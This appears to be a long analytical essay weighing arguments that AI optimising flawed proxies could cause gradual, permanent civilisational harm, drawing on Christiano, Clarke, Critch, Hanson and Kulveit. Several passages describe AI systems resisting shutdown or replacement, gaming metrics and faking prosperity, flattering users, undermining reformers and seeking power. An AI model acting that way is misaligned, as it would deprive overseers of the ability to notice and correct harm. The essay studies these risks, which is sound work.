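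People who leave Facebook still live among people who use it. Suppose engagement ranking had rewarded angry politicians so consistently that everyone, on or off the platform, felt 10 degrees colder towards the other party. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand users would find no difference between its groups, because both would have cooled equally. The null results neither exclude nor support this possibility, but there is some reason to doubt it. Stray and colleagues estimate that partisan dislike in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees per year over the past few decades, and Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm only in 2016, so something else must have caused much of the increase.

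The strength of the optimization is also unknown. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, true value rises while the optimizer uses up spare resources and falls only once it starts taking them from beauty. Slightly better feeds with worse politics, and flattering advice that users rate highly, could occur while true value is rising or while it is falling. To tell which, researchers would need to run the same ranking system at several strengths and independently measure how its users' lives were going at each. These studies observe deployed systems at one strength at a time, and all of those systems optimize much less thoroughly than the ones in Christiano's stories.

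## Whether people would notice and correct the proxy

Studies with thousands of volunteers have not settled whether engagement ranking leaves society worse off. Premise 3, that people do not correct the damage, is more plausible when harm is this hard to judge, but some failures are obvious. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Critics of the gradual stories think people usually respond to bad proxies this way.

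### Dantzig's diet

In 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig developed the simplex method, a procedure for solving linear programs. Solving a linear program means finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, such as the cost of a basket of food, within limits on other weighted sums, such as a minimum amount of protein. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls using the method to plan his own diet in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and looked for the diet that would make him feel fullest. His proxy for feeling full was the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He told his wife, Anne, to serve whatever diet the computer produced.

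Dantzig's first computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people have the sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next diet included two pounds of bran. After he capped the bran, the diet included two pounds of molasses. Anne then designed a diet herself, using some of the computer's ideas, and he lost 22 pounds.

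One critic of Part I of *What failure looks like* argues that people apply a new method as widely as they can and soon notice where it fails to solve their actual problem. The critic cites computers as a precedent. People have used them for what they do well and have gone on valuing love, honor and justice, which someone in 1950 might have worried people would forget in an age of algorithms. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports in a footnote a broader argument by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution even as people have optimized more and more proxies ever harder.

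People who use a model often know what it leaves out. In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out a minimum-cost diet, and his data were later used for the first large test of the simplex method. According to *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Stigler stressed that nobody recommended eating this diet. The low-cost diets that dieticians designed cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste and variety.

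Defenders of Christiano's story have answered that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore. A learning system, they say, has to act on the world to get results, and its mistakes are subtler. Another reply is that the story concerns an economy run almost entirely by AI, for which there is no precedent. That is true but gives no reason to expect people to do worse there.

The first reply is better, and Dantzig's account supports it. Each of his corrections ruled out a single food without fixing the proxy, and the computer then picked another food that the limits didn't cover. Similarly, the chatbot in the booking experiment stopped lying and began to discourage customers. Anne could end the process because she could judge a whole menu at a glance, but she would probably not have noticed a diet that was slightly short of one vitamin. The precedent shows that common sense catches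 absurd results, but the gradual stories are mostly about results that look good.

### Two further objections

The same critic also argued that if proxies were going to ruin society gradually, the first signs should have been visible by the end of 2019, when companies had already deployed a good deal of machine learning, but saw none. One commenter replied that AI still had little economic effect, and that worries about unfair classifiers were an early sign, since fairness is hard to measure. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had claimed that social media algorithms were making users more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. The later experiments on feeds and chatbots show gaps between proxies and what people want, but no general decline, so they only partly answer the objection.

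The critic still questioned why anyone should single out the difference between goals that are easy and hard to measure, since deep learning has other weaknesses that could also make progress uneven. For example, it needs a lot of data, so it might advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies, for which a country has at most a few hundred yearly figures. A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome its other limits. He thought the problem most likely to remain was getting it to do what people mean rather than what they measure, though he expected progress there too.

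Another reason is specific to premise 3. When nobody can measure a goal, developers can't train a system to pursue it, and people also have trouble noticing when they are moving away from it. This differs from a system that is bad at economic forecasting because it lacks data, since people can see that its forecasts are wrong.

### Whether smarter agents cost more

The economist Robin Hanson based his objection on the large body of economic theory about principal-agent problems, in which one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do something but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may then earn more than it would take to hire them (an agency rent), and the principal may get less than they wanted.

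In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson suggests that such losses usually grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If a principal loses a tenth of a project's value and a better agent doubles that value from 100 to 200, the loss rises from 10 to 20, but the principal keeps 180 instead of 90. Hanson reads Christiano as expecting losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before.

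Hanson knows of no research showing that agency problems get worse when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Economists have found that these problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, or when agents can coordinate more easily, among other factors. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and those agents still earn only modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom would be better off with less capable ministers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for it.

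Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that agents do betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions or rivals will catch and punish AI systems that abuse their position. A twelve-year-old monarch with brilliant ministers is safe only if courts, rival ministers or relatives can detect treason that the monarch would miss.

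Carlier and Davidson reviewed the theory and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so the large literature Hanson relies on hardly covers that case. The models are also sensitive to their assumptions. Most assume that courts enforce contracts, and nearly all assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. He thought such a model might not interest economists much because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption.

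They also asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous agency rents, and he said no. He thought AI systems would earn ordinary rents while people probably became richer in absolute terms. The danger is that the systems accumulate influence, so that people later control a smaller share of the future or lose a conflict. Principal-agent models don't cover this stage. If an employee saves their wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer, economists don't count the shooting as an agency rent.

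This answers Hanson, but it weakens the five-premise argument. If people remain richer until a conflict begins, agency losses have not pushed true value below the status quo baseline, which premise 2 requires them to do. There may also be no decline for anyone to notice. Most of the harm would then come from what AI systems do with their influence, which again raises the question of whether they have goals of their own.

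Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against Christiano's story, though new ones could help estimate the rents. Rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. Competition might keep them low, since an AI system is easy to copy and a principal could choose among many. Hanson replied in the comments that one can criticize any theory for its assumptions, and that his claim was only about the burden of argument. He also noted that real agency relationships already involve many actions that principals don't foresee.

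We can now compare economists' models with actual AI agents. A comment on Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which shopping assistants built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. The older model adapted its behavior more to what the principal could see, which is mild evidence against the idea that smarter agents exploit hidden information more, though both models are now very old. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have already defined the kinds of covert behavior that worry AI researchers. Even if that is right, we can't infer from those definitions how large the losses would be.

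### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a repair that works perfectly in their model, and Neth examines what it requires. The designers first calculate the sensitivity of each feature of the world, which is how much true value would change per unit of resources spent on it. They then include only the most and least sensitive features in the proxy and hold everything else fixed. Optimization moves resources from the least sensitive features to the most sensitive, and the designers choose new features as the sensitivities change.

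In their content recommender example, a proxy that values revenue and diversity equally moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 each. A second proxy does the same for engagement and well-being, which brings total value to its maximum. But to choose these proxies, someone had to measure diversity and well-being, which the original proxy left out. Neth points out that people who could measure every feature, and how much true value depends on each, would hardly need a proxy.

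A company can instead track several proxies and require good results on all of them. This helps when the proxies fail in different ways, because one reward model may not overrate the same answers as another. But if all the reward models were trained on the same people's judgments, they may share those people's blind spots, and anything that none of the proxies measures is still an omitted feature.

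The least demanding remedy is what Neth calls chill optimization. People optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy before they continue. They need to know whether true value is going up or down, but not by how much. The method doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the start. But it avoids the long decline that Neth's balance conditions predict for an optimizer that never stops.

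This remedy can fail if people notice the decline too late. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, suppose again that the optimizer closes a fifth of the remaining distance to maximum happiness each year. True value then rises from 6 to a peak of about 6.58 late in the third year. If people stop the optimizer then, they keep the whole gain. If they learn of the decline five years late and stop it then, true value is about 5.90, slightly below where it started. With a ten-year delay, it is about 5.11.

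People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Neth notes that optimizing the proxy might be doing good while a hostile agent or a natural disaster does more harm, in which case stopping would be a mistake. Even when the optimization is clearly the cause, laws or institutions may keep it going, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

### When the repairs follow a proxy too

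Christiano expects repairs to a flawed proxy to work only until the world becomes too complicated for people to judge the repairs. After that, people have to use another measurable proxy to choose repairs, and it can fail in the same way as the first.

Two further details in *What failure looks like* make this more plausible. First, the systems optimize partly for the appearance of prosperity, so the figures people would check first are the most likely to look good. Second, Christiano suggests in Part II that a society that handles small failures well may never get a medium-sized warning. It would have a long record of successful repairs, like the one the critic cites, but little idea of how it would cope with a larger failure.

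Still, a repair that relies on a proxy can work as long as people can use evidence that the optimizer doesn't influence to check whether true value is falling. Dantzig's stomach provided such evidence. In the 2021 story, the machines end up controlling every sensor, so no such evidence remains.

### A fast signal and a slow one

YouTube used to recommend videos based on how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. YouTube explained later that year that the system rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching. Uploaders known as "Reply Girls" took advantage of this. In WNYC Studios' *YouTube's Reply Girls and Other Irrelevant Videos*, Cristos Goodrow of YouTube agreed that viewers who quickly abandon a video are showing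 that it doesn't interest them.

In March 2012, YouTube switched its metric from views to time watched. According to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*, views fell by almost 20% in a day, as the company had expected. Watch time rose sharply, and most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. This is a clear counterexample to premise 3, since YouTube deliberately cut the number it had been trying to raise. But conditions favored the correction, because people left bad videos within seconds, YouTube could see this in its own records, and longer viewing was also good for business.

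Watch time was also flawed. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré describes viewers who stay to the end for a payoff that never comes, like those of the hypothetical video service. To detect such cases, YouTube asks people to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. The repair therefore now relies on a learned proxy, as Christiano's account would suggest. YouTube can still check the predictions against new survey answers, which is useful unless the recommendations also change how people answer.

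The surveys would not reveal whether the same recommendations were making a country's politics more hostile. Suppose recommendations added 0.3 points a year on a 100-point scale to the existing growth in partisan dislike, and researchers surveyed 1,000 people each year whose answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. Even if the researchers knew exactly how the old trend would have continued, the extra dislike would take more than five years to exceed twice the survey's standard error. Because they don't know how it would have continued, people could blame television or the economy for the extra dislike. Viewers might also keep giving every video five stars, since many enjoy seeing their opponents attacked.

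Premise 3 is therefore weak for harms that people feel quickly and can trace to a cause, and much stronger for slow harms with several possible causes. The gradual stories depend on the most important losses being of the second kind. But people can sometimes correct even these. By the 1950s, doctors had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies disputed it for decades, but they didn't control the hospital and death records, and smoking eventually fell a lot in many rich countries. A late correction can still prevent much of the harm, unless the losses are locked in by then.

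## What could make the harm civilizational and permanent

Tobacco companies delayed a correction for decades but could not prevent one forever. Delay alone does not satisfy premise 4, which requires that the losses affect a whole civilization and that people have no practical way to undo them later.

### Extinction, lost control and recoverable harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. Human extinction means that every living person has died. In irreversible civilizational collapse, some people may survive, but they have permanently lost the ability to keep or rebuild a civilization with a viable future. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people are healthy and rich.

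Harm can also be civilizational without being permanent. If the world's power grids and payment systems failed for a year, millions of people might die, but civilization could recover if the survivors were able to rebuild and govern themselves.

Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to argue for, because people live in many places under different conditions, and some would probably adapt to almost any disaster. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to direct events, and finally can't take the decisions back. Delegation alone doesn't make the loss of control permanent. A city that hires an AI system to run its buses can regain control if it can cancel the contract and find another operator.

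The gradual stories lead most naturally to disempowerment, but a disempowered society need not be worse off than ours. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) considers four worlds that might result from the scenario in Part I of Christiano's essay. In the worst, humans slowly die out, much as insect species do when people take over their habitat. In the next, AI has cured disease and aging, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds. In the third, life is better than today, but human values are only one force among many, and people can use perhaps 1% of the universe's resources that they could have had. In the last, people lead worthwhile lives because they corrected the proxies along the way, but they still miss out on much of what was possible.

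Only the first two worlds are below the status quo baseline. Clarke thinks Christiano had the third in mind, but sees no clear reason to expect it over the others. If Clarke is right about the third world, premise 4 could be true there and premise 2 false, but the five-premise argument needs both to be true of the same world.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke assumes that AI systems already run a very large part of the economy and that developers can give them only easily measured goals. Five mechanisms could then prevent people from changing course.

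The first is short-term incentives, which create a collective action problem. A company or government that gives up a profitable AI system falls behind those that keep theirs, so each has a reason to continue even if all would gain by stopping together. In Clarke's example, a police chief knows that crime-prediction software is biased, but hiring more staff to deal with the bias would cost money, and a rise in reported crime could damage the chief's career. The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned this example in a comment on Clarke's post because people who thought it through might prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted the point but added that using the software might entrench it and set a precedent for later, more harmful uses.

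The second mechanism is regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems will oppose limits on them, as when Facebook spent \$17 million lobbying the American government in 2019. The third is genuine ambiguity about whether anything is wrong. Defenders of the systems can point to rising incomes and better health statistics, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

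Dependency and deskilling are the fourth mechanism. Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse than it could have been. People would probably try to modify the grid or refute the research, but they wouldn't switch the power off, because doing so would destabilize society and might start wars. Dependence on AI could go further than dependence on electricity, because people would also lose skills. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, governments might close most medical and law schools to save money.

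The fifth is opposition to people taking influence back. AI systems might do their jobs so well that every indicator looks good and nobody sees a reason to intervene. They might also resist deliberately, because replacing a system that scores well on reported security would lower that score. Clarke thinks the form of resistance depends on how general the systems are. A police system that minimizes complaints received by the end of the day has no reason to run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

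According to Clarke, the first three mechanisms could lead people to rely on the systems even after some had noticed the danger, and the last two could make a delay permanent. Shah also expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition.

### The colonization of New Zealand

Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 only the Māori lived there. By 1872 the British had gained a large share of control over the country's future, and Māori values have since been one influence on it among several.

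Much of the early contact was peaceful, and trade made the Māori richer, so it was reasonable to disagree about whether the British were a threat. Each tribe also had a strong reason to trade for guns, because those without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the land the British bought let more settlers come and take over the country's farming. In 1848 they bought over 30% of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law, and fought the Māori in the New Zealand Wars.

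The comparison shows that a society can give up influence through a series of trades that each make sense at the time, but it is weaker evidence of what makes the loss permanent. The British wanted land, planned ahead, and used force when bargaining no longer suited them. Without the confiscations and wars, the Māori would have had a much better chance of recovering their position, for instance by refusing further sales once guns were evenly spread. For AI systems to play the part of the British, they would have to be power-seeking, meaning that they acquire or keep influence because it serves their goals.

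The history also suggests that people can sometimes partly reverse such losses. Since 1975, a permanent commission, the Waitangi Tribunal, has investigated breaches of the treaty, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation. This happened because the Māori survived and could make claims that many other New Zealanders recognized as just. It isn't clear that AI systems would recognize similar claims from humans.

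### The power-seeking objection

A commenter discussing an overview of AI threat models argued that the gradual story needs a mechanism that could plausibly turn misaligned AI into an existential catastrophe without assuming that the AI seeks power, and that none of Clarke's mechanisms has been shown to do this.

The commenter saw no reason why incentive problems and ambiguity, which already exist, should become much worse over hundreds of years if the AI systems weren't seeking power. Regulatory capture could lock in the bad values of the people who own the systems, but then the problem is those people, and research on making AI do what its owners want would not help much. Dependency on AI doesn't necessarily lock in bad AI, because a society that can't live without recommendation systems can still improve them, as YouTube did when it changed its metric. Only opposition by the AI systems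 themselves, which is a form of power-seeking, clearly produces lock-in.

A commenter who replied in the same discussion accepted the conclusion. The commenter also regarded the catastrophic versions of the story as cases of misaligned power-seeking, and called this "the main way the problem is locked in." Difficulty with hard-to-measure goals might also prevent people from using AI to improve government, the commenter thought, but that would be a missed opportunity rather than an existential risk.

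This is the most serious objection to premise 4. The gradual stories could still be true, since AI systems might seek power. But if they can only do so in situations unlike those in training, premise 5 is false.

The commenter's treatment of regulatory capture is less convincing as a test of premise 4, because whether alignment research would help is a separate question from whether the loss would be permanent. A small group of owners with obedient AI systems might keep control indefinitely, even if none of the systems had a goal of its own. But the systems would be doing what their owners wanted, so the catastrophe would have little to do with bad proxies.

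Temporary delays can also make a permanent loss more likely. Suppose that each year people correct the problem with probability c and something irreversible happens with probability h. If both are small, the chance that the irreversible event comes first is about h/(h + c). With h at 0.5% and c at 5%, this is about 9%. If short-term incentives, lobbying and ambiguity lower c to 1%, it rises to about 33%. So the first three mechanisms could greatly increase the risk even if they don't lock anything in. If h is zero, however, they only postpone the correction.

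Climate change, another of Clarke's precedents, has this structure. Companies had short-term reasons to burn fossil fuels, five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 onwards, and scientists did not reach a consensus on the cause until the 1990s. The delay did lasting damage because of the physics of the climate. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to say what, other than a power-seeking system, would do the irreversible damage in the case of AI.

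### Competition between institutions

Competition is one way the harm could become civilizational and permanent. A participant in a related discussion argued that power-seeking doesn't have to begin with a machine that reasons about its goals, since economic selection favors whatever gains resources. In his workshop talk, Christiano similarly distinguished why AI systems will be in a position to disempower humanity from why they might be motivated to. Competition could put them in that position even if they had no such motive.

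Suppose fully automated companies own 1% of all capital and companies with human managers own the rest. If the automated companies grow by 8% a year and the others by 5%, the automated ones will own half of all capital after about 163 years. If AI speeds up the whole economy so that the rates are 50% and 30%, this takes about 32 years. No company has to plan this result, because managers who want to keep people in charge lose ground to those who don't.

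Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described where this might lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that many AI systems and institutions share power. In his story, companies automate their management because automated companies make faster and better deals. These companies increasingly trade with one another and form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without people. People eventually realize that the web does not serve them, but by then they depend on it and can't stop it. Its factories gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

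Unlike most versions of the gradual story, this one includes a mechanism for human extinction. Machines could operate in a wider range of temperatures and atmospheres than people can survive. Keeping the planet habitable for people might be expensive, and it would not happen automatically in an economy that no longer depended on them.

This could happen even if every company measured its results accurately. Suppose 100 companies each run a process that earns 10 units for its owners and does 50 units of damage to the water supply, and the damage falls equally on all 100 groups of owners. A group that stops its own process gives up 10 units and avoids only 0.5 units of damage, so no group stops. With all 100 processes running, each group gains 10 units and loses 50 from the damage.

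The obvious remedy is an agreement to stop. Every group of owners would gain from it, and capable AI systems could help them negotiate and check for violations. Governments have sometimes reached such agreements without AI, as when they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. So the production web becomes permanent only if people fail to agree before the damage is irreversible, or if something prevents them from enforcing an agreement. Critch emphasizes speed because rules and institutions usually take years to develop. But his account also involves some resistance by the companies' own systems, because he describes their facilities as well defended by the time people try to stop them.

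Agriculture may be the best precedent for an unplanned lock-in of this kind. Clarke cites evidence that early farmers had poorer diets, harder physical work and more epidemics than the hunter-gatherers before them. But farming supported larger populations, which displaced their neighbors, and after a few generations the farmers had too many people to feed and too few hunting skills to go back. Archaeologists disagree about whether farming made life worse. If it did, competition kept a harmful change in place for thousands of years. The harm wasn't permanent, though, since farming societies eventually became far healthier and richer than any hunter-gatherers had been. They also depended on human labor throughout, which an automated economy would not.

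### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, buy and protest, but also because these systems can't function without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. The paper's central concern is that if AI systems can fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if no law changes.

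They compare the political danger to the one in states that live on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and often gives less attention to what they want. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. So income that doesn't depend on citizens makes bad government easier, but not inevitable.

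Even an oil state needs people to enforce its orders. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides during an uprising, and the government fell. An automated army would remove this check even if it had no political aims of its own. Automated offices would remove another check, employees who are willing to tell outsiders when records are wrong. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime figures and officers' activity. In New York, reported crime was at one point down by 80%, but officers said in interviews that crime had fallen by only about 40%. If both figures were right, about two-thirds of the remaining crimes were missing from the records.

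Shah doubted that replacing individual officers with AI systems would make such manipulation harder to discover, because researchers can examine a neural network more thoroughly than a person. He thought a single system that replaced a whole institution might be harder to understand. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest in this case, where nobody inside the institution could refuse an order or speak to a journalist.

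The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on influencing politics, and politicians who no longer need taxpayers have less reason to resist. AI-generated media could persuade people that these changes are normal or desirable. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system decides to take it.

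One difficulty is that the companies would still have owners. In a 2019 essay on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano argued that people whose AI systems do what they want could gain influence using roughly the same strategies as an unaligned AI, and decide later how to use that influence. If so, owners could automate their companies completely, stay competitive, and still direct the profits to human purposes. Their AI systems would also tell them honestly, if asked, whether the owners were about to lose control.

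This helps people who own something. Most people live mainly on their wages, and they could lose nearly all their influence while a few thousand owners kept theirs. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humanity as a whole might not be disempowered, because some humans would still determine its future. Most people would probably still call it a catastrophe. It would last only as long as the owners or their heirs wanted, but that might be a very long time.

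### Permanence without competent machines

To last for centuries, a bad arrangement has to survive wars, epidemics, new technologies and new political movements. The people running its institutions can adapt to these events, but some of them may also want to change the arrangement. Once AI systems have replaced those people, the systems have to adapt instead. If the interpolation view is right, they should eventually fail when something sufficiently new happens, and people might then regain control.

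Frequent retraining could keep the systems useful if the world changed slowly enough. But premise 4 requires the arrangement to survive every serious challenge, including the first of its kind, and retraining can't help with a challenge that succeeds before any data about it exist. Anyone who fully accepts the interpolation objection should therefore doubt that machines could keep people out of power forever.

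That person should worry more about collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, together weaken a society. A further shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. This can happen without any system competently pursuing a strange goal. In Part II of Christiano's essay, too, some systems simply malfunction during a crisis and make it worse.

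Bad proxies could contribute to this. In a footnote, Clarke imagines a health-advice system that minimizes deaths over the next few months of a pandemic. It might recommend a complete lockdown, which could cause more deaths later through poverty and poor mental health. If many governments used the same system, they would all make the same mistake at once. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures are more likely to be correlated when essential institutions share models.

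But the accumulative account does not easily explain why recovery would be impossible. A society that had closed its medical schools would suffer badly if its AI doctors failed, but it would still have textbooks and some older doctors, and could probably train new doctors within a decade or two. People in poorer regions might depend less on the failed systems and could help others rebuild. The harm would be permanent only if the shock also destroyed these resources, or if the collapse led to something worse, such as a large nuclear war. That is possible, but the bad proxies would then be only an indirect cause.

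### Goodhart effects or competition

We can imagine removing either the bad proxies or the competition to see how much this route depends on Goodhart effects. In the example of the 100 companies, the profits are real and the owners want them, so better measurement wouldn't prevent the damage. Competition and the lack of an agreement are enough to cause it. If we removed the competition instead, the bad proxies would remain, but a single authority could stop an AI system without falling behind anyone. The authority might not notice the harm or might not care, but it would be under much less pressure to continue.

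So the harm is hard to stop mostly because of competition, but Goodhart effects help explain why a growing economy would harm people at all. In a fully automated economy that trades mostly with itself, companies would no longer need healthy workers or willing customers, so profit could keep rising while people became worse off. This is an extremal effect across a whole society, even if each system still makes only familiar decisions.

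The reply that owners would remain in charge could also fail if the proxies are bad. An owner's wealth might grow only on paper, as in Christiano's story, and the owner might learn only in a crisis that the company's systems no longer carried out instructions that conflicted with their targets. Clarke's first three mechanisms could keep owners from checking sooner. Owners might still be able to replace systems that failed to obey only because nobody had trained them to, but systems that worked to prevent their replacement would be seeking power.

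Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested in a comment on Clarke's post that competition would probably lead to such systems anyway. Companies and armies gain much from AI that can plan far ahead in open-ended situations, so each has a reason to build it. She expected these systems to benefit their users at first, then destroy everything of human value. Such systems make the harm more likely to be permanent, but only if they can pursue their goals in situations their training did not cover.
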